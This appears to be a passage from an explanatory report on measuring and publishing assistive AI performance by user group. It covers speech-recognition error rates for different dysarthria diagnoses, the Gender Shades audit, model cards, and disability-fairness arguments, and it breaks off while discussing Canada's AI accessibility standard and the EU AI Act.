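# Reporting whom assistive AI helps least: how to measure, publish and act on differences between user groups

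## What assistive AI is and how an average hides the people it fails

Assistive AI is artificial intelligence that helps a person do a task, especially one that a disability makes hard or impossible to do alone. Speech recognition, which turns spoken words into text, lets someone who cannot type dictate a message. Someone whose speech is hard for strangers to understand can also use it to show them the words. Image description software describes photographs to blind people or reads the label on a medicine bottle aloud. Automatic captions show speech as text for people who are deaf or hard of hearing.

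These tools belong to the older, wider category of assistive technology. The World Health Organization (WHO) lists speech recognition and captioning alongside wheelchairs, glasses and hearing aids. WHO's *Assistive technology* (2024) defines assistive products as those that maintain or improve a person's functioning in cognition, communication, hearing, mobility, self-care or vision. More than 2.5 billion people need at least one. The Royal Society's *Disability technology* (2025), a report from the UK's national academy of sciences, drew on a survey of disabled people in the UK. More than half of those who used digital assistive technology said they could not live the way they do without it.

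Assistive AI helps some users more than others. Developers and researchers usually report a system's performance as one average over everyone tested, which doesn't show whose results fell far below it.

### Tools for disabled people and tools for everyone

Some assistive AI is designed for disabled users from the start, but much of it, such as phone dictation and video call captions, is made for the general public and used by disabled people as an aid. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, make the same distinction. They argue that disability needs its own approach to fairness in both cases, because the law treats it differently from race or gender. The Royal Society wants governments to consider the smartphone an assistive technology, since it combines voice-to-text, screen magnification, captioning and navigation in one device.

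This distinction matters for testing because a developer who tries out a general tool on the general public will meet few people with any particular disability, so a failure that affects only them barely changes the result. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes such a failure in Whisper, a free speech recogniser from OpenAI whose largest version was trained on about 5 million hours of audio. Whisper transcribed Lobo's speech very well. Condado has cerebral palsy, and people who do not know him have trouble understanding him. When he read 100 test sentences aloud, the largest version made about 30 word errors for every 100 words he spoke.

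Condado then retrained Whisper on a few hours of his own recordings and built AVoz, a phone application that listens to him and repeats his words in a synthetic voice. AVoz is a special-purpose aid built on a general tool, so the line between the two is not always sharp. An average can also hide failures in a tool made for disabled people, because its users may differ from one another as much as from everybody else.

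### Groups, and how to count errors

Whom a system serves is a central concern of human-centred machine learning, the study and design of machine learning around the people who use it or are affected by it. The field draws on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Chancellor (2022), in *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, describes it as a set of practices that give human and social concerns as much weight as technical innovation, and admits that the term is hard to define because others have tied it to particular values, methods or subject areas.

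A group here is a set of users who share a trait relevant to the system, such as a diagnosis, severity level, language or skin tone. Disaggregated evaluation means testing a system and reporting the results for each group as well as overall. A performance gap is a difference in the system's accuracy between groups.

For speech recognition, the standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

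word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the recogniser replaced (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions), and N the number of words the person spoke. If someone says ten words and the recogniser replaces one, drops one and adds one, the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. A lower rate is better. The rate can exceed 100% because the recogniser can add any number of words while N stays fixed.

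The formula counts all errors equally, but some matter less than others in use. In an example from Condado and Lobo, "I want ice cream" comes out as "I want I scream". That is two errors in four words, a rate of 50%, yet nobody would notice once a synthetic voice read the sentence aloud. They also describe what the rates mean in conversation. At around 30%, the listener has to guess constantly, asks for repetition and loses patience. At 12.4%, the rate Condado reached after retraining the largest version, about seven words in eight are right and the conversation can flow. This is one man's experience in one language, but it helps in interpreting the percentages below.

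### One recogniser, four diagnoses

Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested 25 systems on recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech. The recordings came from the Speech Accessibility Project, a large collection of US English speech from adults with Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. They used the 11,218 recordings with complete clinical ratings of features such as imprecise consonants or a breathy voice.

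Each system first transcribed the recordings "zero-shot", meaning with no extra training on this collection. Moure and colleagues scored the transcripts using the project's conventions. They compared each transcript with two reference versions, one that kept the speaker's hesitations and one that left them out, and took the lower error rate. They capped the rate for any single recording at 100%, so that a recogniser stuck repeating one word hundreds of times could not dominate the total, and then averaged over all recordings.

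Qwen3-ASR, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Alibaba, came first with a word error rate of 13.4%. The table breaks that figure down by diagnosis, next to the results for Qwen3-Omni, a more general model from the same company, and for the largest version of Whisper. The bottom row is a simple average of the four group rates.

| Diagnosis | Speakers | Recordings | Qwen3-ASR | Qwen3-Omni | Whisper large-v3 |
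|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 249 | 7,504 | 7.3% | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| ALS | 70 | 1,594 | 17.6% | 19.4% | 18.2% |
| Down syndrome | 21 | 358 | 22.7% | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| Cerebral palsy | 97 | 1,762 | 33.3% | 36.5% | 34.8% |
| All recordings | 437 | 11,218 | 13.4% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Four groups weighted equally | | | 20.2% | 21.7% | 21.8% |

The best system in the test made about one error in every fourteen words for speakers with Parkinson's disease and one in every three for speakers with cerebral palsy. No group had a rate close to the average of 13.4%. Judged against Condado's conversations, the average looks almost low enough for the system to be usable, but the rate for speakers with cerebral palsy is too high.

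The average looks good because two thirds of the recordings, 7,504 of 11,218, come from speakers with Parkinson's disease. Each group adds its error rate multiplied by its share of the recordings. Parkinson's disease contributes 4.9 percentage points, ALS 2.5, Down syndrome 0.7 and cerebral palsy 5.2. These add up to 13.3, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. A small group can therefore fare very badly without anyone noticing. If Qwen3-ASR had got every word wrong for every speaker with Down syndrome, its overall error rate would still have been below 16%, lower than the rates of 17 of the 25 systems tested.

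With the four groups weighted equally, Qwen3-ASR's rate is 20.2%. Other mixes of speakers give other answers, even though nothing about the recogniser changes:

- *CANDOR* (2026), a collection that brings together dysarthric speech data from many sources, includes 420 speakers with Parkinson's disease from the Speech Accessibility Project, 311 with ALS, 240 with cerebral palsy and 165 with Down syndrome. Weighted in those proportions, the same four error rates average 17.8%.
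- The project's 2026 competition for speech recognisers had hidden test sets with only 13 speakers with Parkinson's disease, against 66 with ALS, 58 with cerebral palsy and 32 with Down syndrome. That mix would give 23.2%.
- In the subsets that *Time vs. Layer* (2026) drew from an earlier release of the same data, Parkinson's disease accounts for roughly 80 to 90% of the recordings. An average over those would sit much closer to 7.3%.

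Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) report an example of this effect in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*. Their competition entry made more errors on the first hidden test set than on their own panel of 41 speakers. When they reweighted the panel to match the published mix of diagnoses in the hidden sets, the character error rate on it (the same measure, counted in letters instead of words) rose from 6.09% to 6.79%, so the change in mix may explain part of the shortfall.

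None of these mixes is the correct one. A company that knows who its customers are could reasonably weight each group by its number of customers if it wants to estimate the total number of errors it will cause. Equal weighting gives 21 speakers with Down syndrome as much influence as 249 with Parkinson's disease, even though a figure from 21 people is unreliable. No weighted average will tell a person with cerebral palsy what to expect, so the four separate figures have to appear beside the average.

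The pattern holds across products. Speakers with Parkinson's disease had the lowest error rate on all 25 systems, and speakers with cerebral palsy had the highest on 24 of them. Error rates also rose with the severity of the speech disorder. These figures do not apply directly to everyone with these conditions, because the rated recordings make up only about 3% of the collection and lean towards more severe and more varied speech. The rated recordings also include nobody who had had a stroke, so that group has no error rate, and the average does not show that the group is missing.

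The study mainly tested whether models transcribe speech better when given information about the speaker. Moure and colleagues gave ten models that accept written instructions either the speaker's diagnosis, with a short description of how it affects speech, or a full profile of clinical ratings. In most cases this made little difference or did harm. With the full profile, for example, Voxtral-Small's error rate rose from 13.9% to 18.9%. A change that appears to do nothing on average may still help some people and hurt others. The full profile raised Qwen3-Omni's error rate by only 0.4 percentage points overall, but the rate rose by 1.0 point for speakers with Parkinson's disease and fell by 1.9 points for those with cerebral palsy. No group improved reliably across the ten models.

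An average for one diagnosis also hides differences between the people who have it. The largest version of Whisper had a word error rate of 34.8% for speakers with cerebral palsy in the US recordings and about 30% for Condado in Portuguese. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026) tried it on a Czech teenager who has severe dysarthria after a spinal injury and breathes through a permanent opening in the windpipe, and it got no words right.

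### Accuracy is not the same as benefit

The group for which a system is least accurate is not always the group it helps least, because benefit depends on how much better off someone is with the system than with the best alternative they would otherwise have. Nadrchal and colleagues later built a recogniser for the Czech teenager alone. On a set of 25 short utterances it still had a character error rate of 56.5%, which would make it useless to most users. But eight listeners who did not know the speaker had a rate of 118% on the same recordings, and four of the speaker's own assistants averaged 70.8%. The speaker considers the system useful. The comparison somewhat overstates the recogniser's advantage, because in daily life the assistants can also read lips and ask questions, and the best of the four did better than the recogniser even from sound alone. Even so, a person whom strangers cannot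 understand at all may gain more from a poor recogniser than a person whom most people already understand would gain from an excellent one.

### What a reader can do with results by group

Results by group help readers choose a tool, repair it, or decide whether to release it. The best choice can depend on who will use the tool. Qwen3-ASR and Qwen3-Omni perform almost equally overall, but Qwen3-Omni made slightly fewer errors for speakers with Parkinson's disease (6.8% against 7.3%), and Qwen3-ASR made fewer for speakers with cerebral palsy (33.3% against 36.5%). Whisper ranks below Qwen3-Omni overall but did better for both speakers with ALS and speakers with cerebral palsy, so a speech clinic whose clients mostly have cerebral palsy would pick the wrong one of those two if it relied on the average.

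The separate figures show developers where a system needs work and whether a change actually improves it. Nguyen and colleagues tried many changes to their recogniser and found several that were neutral overall but made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers. They advise others to report accuracy separately by condition, by severity, and by whether the test sentence also appeared in the training data.

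Whoever offers a system to the public must decide whether to release it and on what terms. The system may be ready for some users and not for others, or safe to offer only if people keep the help they already have. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that speech recognition support human communication partners rather than replace them, because it remains much less accurate for some people, especially those with severe cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke.

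## Why researchers are asked for results by group, and how the request arose

The case for reporting results by group is mostly practical, because these results help people choose, repair and release a tool. There is also a moral reason, which is that some users have few alternatives.

### The case for reporting by group

An average score is a good guide only for people whose needs resemble the test set. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular chatbot ranking based on visitors' votes between pairs of answers. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming, and the chatbots ranked differently depending on the topic. Someone who wants help with cooking is therefore using a ranking that software developers strongly influenced.

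That person can at least read a few answers and judge them, but users of assistive AI often can't. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) points out that a blind person has to rely on what an object recogniser reports, and a profoundly deaf person has to trust the captions. Published results for people like them may be their only warning that a system works badly for them.

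Developers tend to fix what they measure. If a group makes up 2% of the test data, cutting its error rate by 10 percentage points improves the average by 0.2 points, and so does cutting everyone else's by about 0.2 points. A team that looks only at the average will do whichever is easier. The same thing happens in training. Guo and colleagues note that a system that learns to maximise an average will probably neglect small groups such as disabled people.

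People often have few alternatives when an assistive tool fails them. The workshop paper *Fairness Issues in AI Systems that Augment Sensory Abilities* observes that tools for blind and deaf users supply information that non-disabled people already have. If a phone misreads a label, a sighted person can read it directly. In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI fairness conversations must include disabled people*, the AI researcher Naomi Saphra says that nerve damage made typing too painful in 2015, just before the start of a PhD. Saphra now writes code and papers by voice and would "absolutely not have a career" without speech recognition.

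Lawrence Weru, a Harvard researcher who stutters, had a worse experience. Siri did not understand his requests for directions when he stuttered, and he remembers being unable to get past his bank's automated phone system. He worries that doctors' appointments and job applications will move to voice systems too. If a voice system that can't understand a caller replaces a human operator who could, the caller is worse off, however well the system works for others.

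Finally, without tests by group, users discover the failures themselves. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT who found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. It also cites crash tests, which began to include dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) reports that gaps in AI systems are still found too often after release, when people have already been harmed. Testing by group before release can prevent some of this harm, but only for the groups that testers think to include.

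### Extra weight for the worst-off

The argument about alternatives often comes with a moral premise, which the technical papers seldom state, that an improvement matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. If we give each person a number for how well their life is going, someone who maximises total benefit wants the largest possible sum of those numbers. A prioritarian first applies a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, to each number and then adds the results. With the square root, raising one person from 1 to 4 adds 1 to this sum, while raising another from 9 to 12 adds only 0.46, although both people gained 3.

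The two views can lead to different choices of system. For example, the clinical profile made Qwen3-Omni worse by 1.0 point for speakers with Parkinson's disease and better by 1.9 points for those with cerebral palsy. The test set had over four times as many recordings from speakers with Parkinson's, so the profile did more harm than good across the two groups combined. It would be worth using only if an error for a speaker with cerebral palsy counted at least 2.2 times as much as an error for a speaker with Parkinson's.

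Someone who maximises total benefit would reply that the extra weight is unnecessary. Ordinary counting already favours people with few alternatives, since speech recognition gives Saphra a career and saves many other people a few minutes of typing. The extra weight can also take time away from common conditions to work on rare ones, and Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, accepts that more diverse training data can make some models worse overall.

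But this person should still want results by group. A developer can use them to find where an hour's work would remove the most errors and to direct each user to the system that suits them best, which raises the total. People disagree more about gaps that take a lot of work to close, and about how many small groups are worth testing.

The premise doesn't imply that every gap is bad, either. The least-helped group is not always the worst-off. For example, captions may do least for people who hear well, but that is no reason to improve them. A developer could also close a gap by making the tool worse for everyone else, but a prioritarian would object because this does nothing for the worst-off.

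### Users who train their own models

In 2016 CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, held a workshop called "human-centred machine learning". Its organisers asked researchers to pay attention to the human work behind a model, such as gathering the data and deciding what to model. Some researchers go further and let users do this work, so that the model fits the individual user instead of an average one.

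Researchers asked 14 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to try this with a sound recogniser, which identifies noises in the user's surroundings. After an interview and a demonstration, the participants spent a week recording sounds they came across, then discussed how it went. They liked it, but their limited experience of sound made it hard to judge whether a recording was representative. Someone who can't judge the training examples will probably struggle to judge the finished recogniser too, so even a personal model needs testing by somebody who can hear the sounds.

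### Gender Shades

The US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results broken down by age, race and gender in 1998, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Researchers have reported face recognition results by race, gender and age since the early 2000s, according to *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021). Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) brought reporting by group to wide attention in AI.

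Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. Existing test sets were unsuitable because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which they reduced to "lighter" and "darker". The table gives the error rates.

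| Group | Share of faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A company could truthfully have advertised accuracy of 88 to 94%. The Face++ column also shows why reporting results by one trait at a time is not enough. The error rate for darker-skinned people as a whole was 16.5%, but it was 0.7% for the men and 34.5% for the women. Researchers call groups defined by two or more traits intersectional.

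Photographs from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by analyzing the South African photographs alone, where image quality was consistent and skin tones varied. The pattern was the same, and Microsoft's software made errors only on darker-skinned women in those photographs.

They asked for "subgroup accuracy reports" and for developers to act on them, since their definition of accountability includes "actively working to close performance gaps where they arise".

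All three companies had released new versions by the time the audit was repeated in August 2018. The difference in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall error had fallen too, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making their systems worse for other users. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. That fits the idea that publicity prompted the repairs, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the year before, so we can't tell how much they had improved without it.

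Trewin, who worked at IBM, wrote in 2018 that the company had cut its disparity by an order of magnitude. On the auditors' photographs, the disparity had roughly halved. The two figures may come from different test sets, but the discrepancy is a good reason to want outside tests alongside a company's own.

### Model cards

Gender Shades was an outside test of products already on sale. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted whoever releases a model to publish results by group with it. They proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document that states what the model is for, which uses are out of scope, how the developers tested it and on what data. Its results section has two parts, one for single traits and one for intersectional groups.

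To show why the second part matters, they retell a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. Emma DeGraffenreid and others argued that the company discriminated against Black women. The judges noted that General Motors hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, and concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so the figures for women and for Black people each looked fine even though Black women had no chance of a job.

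Mitchell and colleagues expected that developers could use the card to compare models, organisations could use it to decide whether to adopt one, and people affected by a model could use it "to pursue remedies". But the card was only a recommendation, and companies could withhold sensitive details. Mitchell and colleagues also admitted that test sets suitable for results by group were not yet common, which was a serious obstacle for disabled users.

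### Extending the request to disability

Trewin wrote in 2018 that researchers had found race, gender and age discrimination in machine learning models but had not yet explored disability. Trewin argued that disability needed separate treatment because it comes in so many forms and degrees. A developer who finds too few women in a data set can add more, but no comparable step exists for disabled people, whose data may look so unusual that developers discard it as noise. Many people also keep a disability private, with good reason. In one field experiment Trewin cites, mentioning a disability in a job application led to 26% fewer positive responses from employers, even though the disability was unlikely to affect the work.

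Trewin's example of a hiring system shows how a broad category can hide a failure. Of 1,000 applicants, 50 are disabled, and the system picks 20 people to interview. Selecting disabled applicants at the same rate as everyone else means picking one of them. Suppose five of the 50 use a screen reader or magnifier, the online test works badly with these tools, and the system penalises slow answers. It can reject all five for answering slowly and still match the overall rate by picking one of the other 45.

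Trewin asked developers to say whether disabled people took part in data collection, design and testing, to publish the results of fairness tests, and to list known limitations "for specific disability groups". Trewin did not ask for results on every group, because testing all possible subgroups is impractical and there will rarely be enough data.

The following year, Guo and colleagues set out a research programme with four steps: identify where AI systems might fail disabled people, test whether they do, create public data sets for such tests, and develop new methods where existing ones fall short. Their paper mostly covers the first step. In it, they go through the main types of AI and consider whom each might serve badly.

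| Technology | People at risk | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | People with Down syndrome or a cleft lip; blind people | Fails on unfamiliar features, or when a person doesn't face the camera |
| Body and gesture recognition | People with tremor or an amputated arm; wheelchair users | Misreads gestures; a self-driving car misjudges a wheelchair user's path |
| Object and text recognition | Blind people; people with tremor | Makes more errors on blurred or badly framed photographs |
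| Speech recognition | People with dysarthria or a deaf accent; some older people | Transcribes badly, and shuts out people who cannot speak |
| Speech generation | People with cognitive disabilities; blind people | Speaks too fast for some and too slowly for others |
| Text analysis | People with dyslexia; autistic people | Mishandles spelling; misjudges emotion |
| Chatbots and voice assistants | People with dementia or aphasia | Uses words that are too difficult, or offers only written language |
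| Detection of unusual behaviour | Screen reader users; people with motor disabilities | Treats slow responses as a sign of fraud or spam |

Researchers already had evidence for some of these failures. They knew, for instance, that photographs taken by blind people differ in quality from the ones that developers train on. Guo and colleagues offered many of the others as hypotheses and asked the field to test them. The error rates for dysarthric speech in the previous section support one of these hypotheses.

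Guo and colleagues also saw a problem with the obvious remedy, personal models. These may suit people whose needs are rare, but training one takes effort, and the result could be "a two-tiered system" in which general AI works for most people by default and everyone else has to build their own.

### From publishing results to designing the test

Two years later, the five people who wrote that roadmap and three others wrote *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. Testing by group was familiar by then, and Barocas and colleagues made the more demanding request that evaluators explain the choices behind the test, because those choices affect the results. Their running example was face recognition.

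A study can be designed to prove that a gap exists or only to look for one. To prove a gap, researchers must state a hypothesis in advance and account for everything else that could affect accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, found that face recognition systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian, but noted that the cause might be that the time between the two photographs differed between groups. For reasons like this, Barocas and colleagues consider most of the well-known studies exploratory.

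Evaluators also choose which part of the system to test. A program has to find a face before it can identify the person. If evaluators use only photographs in which the program has found a face, the results leave out the people it never detects, and the system looks better for them than it is.

Barocas and colleagues add that some people may not want a system evaluated on their group, whatever the benefits, because a data set that records who belongs to the group can be used against them.

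### What conferences ask of authors

Conferences have considerable power over what researchers report because authors must follow their rules to publish there. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, first used this power to address social effects in 2020, when its call for papers required a statement of each paper's "potential broader impact" and warned that work could be rejected if it would "create or reinforce unfair bias". In 2021 it introduced a checklist and let authors decide where in the paper to discuss possible harms (NeurIPS, 2021). By 2025, its guidance for authors no longer required a section on broader impacts (NeurIPS, 2025).

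The 2026 checklist from NeurIPS has 16 items, and two of them come near to results by group:

- Under "Limitations", authors should "reflect on the factors that influence the performance of the approach". One example is a speech-to-text system that can't reliably caption online lectures because it fails on technical jargon. Captions are assistive AI, yet the example is about vocabulary and leaves out how the lecturer speaks.
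- Under "Broader Impacts", the question is "did you discuss potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Fairness appears among the examples, as "deployment of technologies that could make decisions that unfairly impact specific groups".

A separate item covers error bars and statistical significance, again without mentioning groups. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist, but an author may answer "no" to a question and give a reason. NeurIPS (2026) reminds reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

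The conference's code of ethics, adopted in April 2023 according to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), comes a little closer. Under it, contributors "should consider any suspected biases or limitations to the scope of performance" and inspect for bias by gender, race, sexuality "or other protected characteristics". Only that last phrase covers disability. The code also encourages authors to use templates to document models, and it links to the model cards paper.

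Researchers who work on language mostly submit through ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for conferences in that field. Its current checklist has sharper questions, including "Does the research lead to exclusion of certain groups?" and whether a project might benefit some people while harming others. Authors are also asked to document which demographic groups their data represents, but not how well the system works for each group. Submissions that systematically leave relevant questions without an answer or justification face rejection before review. In 2025, EMNLP, one of the conferences the service supports, also published the answers alongside accepted papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

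So both checklists encourage authors to think about groups, but neither requires results by group. A paper on a captioning tool could satisfy either one while reporting only a single word error rate and admitting under "Limitations" that nobody had tested the tool on deaf speakers. Their requirements are much weaker than what Buolamwini and Gebru or Mitchell and colleagues had asked for. Madaio and colleagues note that conference rules like these often target researchers, whose work may be largely theoretical, rather than the teams that deploy systems. Some standards and laws do apply to those teams.

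### When equal accuracy leaves the injustice intact

Another objection is that results by group would measure the wrong thing even if everyone published them. Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, argue that a fairness test treats injustice as a fault in the software. The test compares outcomes for people who differ only in disability, and if the outcomes differ, the usual remedy is better data. Nobody has to ask who decided to build the system, who gains power from it, or why disabled people were at a disadvantage to begin with.

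Their main example is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and movements. Developers train it on data from children who already have a diagnosis, and diagnosis is biased by gender, race and class. The software may therefore miss autistic girls and children of colour. Testing by group would reveal this, and more varied data might correct it. Bennett and Keyes think the corrected version could still do harm, because it would strengthen psychiatrists' authority over autistic people and attach a label that has exposed children to harmful therapies and worse. In this report's terms, the performance gap could be zero and the benefit still negative for every group.

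Bennett and Keyes also discuss computer vision for blind people, where object recognition works less well on household items from poorer and non-Western homes. Developers can improve that, but the improved tool still moves judgement from the blind user to an expensive commercial device, and its usefulness to blind people can be used to argue for surveillance technology that others will misuse. Bennett and Keyes grant that applying a fairness principle is "an improvement over inaction", but they call fairness "highly dangerous" as the centre of the debate about disability and AI.

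Supporters of testing by group concede part of this. Barocas and colleagues say that performance gaps are only one kind of harm, and that stereotyping and demeaning outputs need other methods. Guo and colleagues say that it is important to ask whether building certain kinds of AI is ethical at all, and that listing a technology in their roadmap does not mean they endorse it.

Their best reply, though, is what happened after Gender Shades. According to Barocas and colleagues, the study contributed to calls for action and to legislation. One of the three companies later announced that it would stop developing face-based systems, and another that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments. Measurements of accuracy thus helped people question whether a technology should be in use, as Bennett and Keyes want them to. Bennett and Keyes's own argument also draws on measurements by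 group, including the study of household objects.

Binns and Kirkham argue that equality law and data protection law together give disabled people's organisations new ways to contest harmful uses of AI. Their argument bears on Bennett and Keyes's complaint that fairness does not change who holds power, though they were not responding to it. An organisation will have a stronger case that a system disadvantages its members if it has separate figures for them.

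None of this addresses whether people want these tools. Maitreya Shah, a blind lawyer and researcher interviewed by the Harvard Gazette, says nobody asks autistic people whether they want tools that diagnose autism. Shah also describes a paradox in which leaving disabled people out of the data invites discrimination, but including them means sorting them into identity categories, and many people will fit none of them.

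The objection is strongest where somebody else uses the system on a disabled person, as in diagnosis, because equal accuracy is very little evidence of whether that person is better off. The objection is weaker for a tool such as Saphra's dictation software, which the user chose and can stop using. The error rate of such a tool matters a great deal, and Saphra says the fall in errors over the years has been very important.

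## What standards and laws require

Conference checklists let authors decide whether to report results by group. Standards bodies and lawmakers have gone further, but as of December 2026 almost no maker of assistive AI is legally required to publish such results.

### Canada's standard on AI and disability

The most direct requirement is in *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Canadian national standard with the number CAN-ASC-6.2:2025. Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, published it in December 2025. According to its press release, *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, disabled people and members of other disadvantaged groups made up most of the committee that wrote the standard.

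Under clause 11.1.3, organisations "shall assess and report AI system performance using disaggregated results for people with disabilities". "Shall" marks a requirement of the standard, while "should" marks advice. A developer who publishes only an overall word error rate therefore does not comply.

The clause doesn't specify who should receive the results or which disabilities they should cover. A literal reading might allow a developer to publish one figure for disabled users and another for everyone else, which would hide differences as large as those between diagnoses in the dysarthria test described earlier. Clause 12.2.2 supports a more detailed reading because it requires risk assessments to consider "the broadest range of people with disabilities as possible". Accessibility Standards Canada kept the wording loose deliberately, explaining that disabled people's needs vary too much,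 and AI changes too fast, for precise technical requirements. It promises more detailed guidance later.

Clause 11.1.2 requires organisations to test and adjust their systems until they "perform comparably" for disabled people and for others in accuracy, reliability and robustness (roughly, how well a system copes with unusual input or conditions). The standard doesn't define "comparably", but Qwen3-ASR's error rate of 33.3% for people with cerebral palsy is hard to call comparable with its 7.3% for people with Parkinson's disease, let alone with its rate for people who have no speech disorder.

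A company that treated this clause as a condition for release might have to withhold tools that help people despite making many errors, as the Czech teenager's recogniser does. The clause probably makes more sense as a goal, because it belongs to a section under which organisations "shall make efforts" to give disabled people equitable benefits.

Clause 10.2.3 comes closest to addressing benefit. It applies when an organisation considers AI as an accommodation, meaning a change that lets a disabled person take part in work or use a service. The organisation must first "evaluate potential inequities in collaboration with the intended beneficiary", because people whose way of communicating is missing from the training data may gain less than others.

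Suppose an employer wants to replace a deaf employee's human captioner with automatic captions. The employer can't tell from a published error rate whether the captions can handle this team's accents and jargon. They could use both side by side in a few real meetings and let the employee judge. Unlike an accuracy test, this compares the tool with the help the employee already has.

The standard's example is sign language. Replacing human interpreters with AI can harm signers, particularly in courts and hospitals, so AI should be used only if the signer agrees, and they should be free to switch to a human at any time. However, this advice is in an explanatory note, and notes in the standard contain no requirements.

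### Why proportional data are not enough

Clause 11.1.1 of the standard forbids organisations to underrepresent disabled people in training data. Collecting data that match the population is a common remedy for poor results, but clause 11.2.6 warns that disabled people will probably remain outliers even with full proportional representation. The standard calls the resulting harm "statistical discrimination", which is the harm that reasoning from averages does to people far from the average.

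If one in 200 of a bank's callers has severe dysarthria and the bank trains its phone system on recordings in that proportion, the data match its customers. But a system trained to lower its average error will still tend to neglect so small a group. Callers with dysarthria also differ from one another, so recordings of one caller are less useful for recognising the others. Including more of their recordings than their share of customers may help, but some callers will still sound unlike anyone in the data.

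Better data is therefore only part of the remedy. Clause 11.2.6 prohibits organisations from subjecting disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent, their understanding and access to an equivalent alternative. An alternative is equivalent only if it matches the AI in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. A human operator who answers after 40 minutes would not qualify if the automated system answers at once.

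### Who has to follow the Canadian standard

The standard is voluntary, and Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce it. It is meant for federally regulated organisations, such as banks, airlines and telephone companies. The agency can recommend a standard to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, and a regulation could then make it compulsory.

Contracts are a quicker way to bind suppliers to the standard. A government department or bank that buys a captioning tool can demand conformity with the standard, which has its own clauses on procurement, verifying suppliers' claims and ending contracts. But according to the press release, organisations can use the standard "in whole or in part", so a buyer could adopt most of it and leave out clause 11.1.3.

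### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but most of its detailed duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Two of its provisions deal with results by group.

The EU AI Act requires a provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to give instructions to deployers, the organisations that use it in their work. *Article 13*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the current wording. The instructions must include, "when appropriate", the system's "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends it to be used.

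The second concerns the technical file that a provider must prepare for regulators and for the independent bodies that check some products before sale. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this file to give the system's overall accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons". This requirement omits the words "when appropriate", although the whole list applies only "as applicable" to the system. Regulators may therefore see results that a provider considered unnecessary for its customers.

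Neither provision mentions disability or specifies how finely to divide users into groups. Both cover only the groups for whom the provider intends the system, so a company that describes its recogniser as intended for people with typical speech would have little reason to report results for people with dysarthria. Someone who uses a tool at home for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so the duty to inform deployers was not written for that person.

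### Which assistive tools count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the first applies when the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that regulated products include medical devices.

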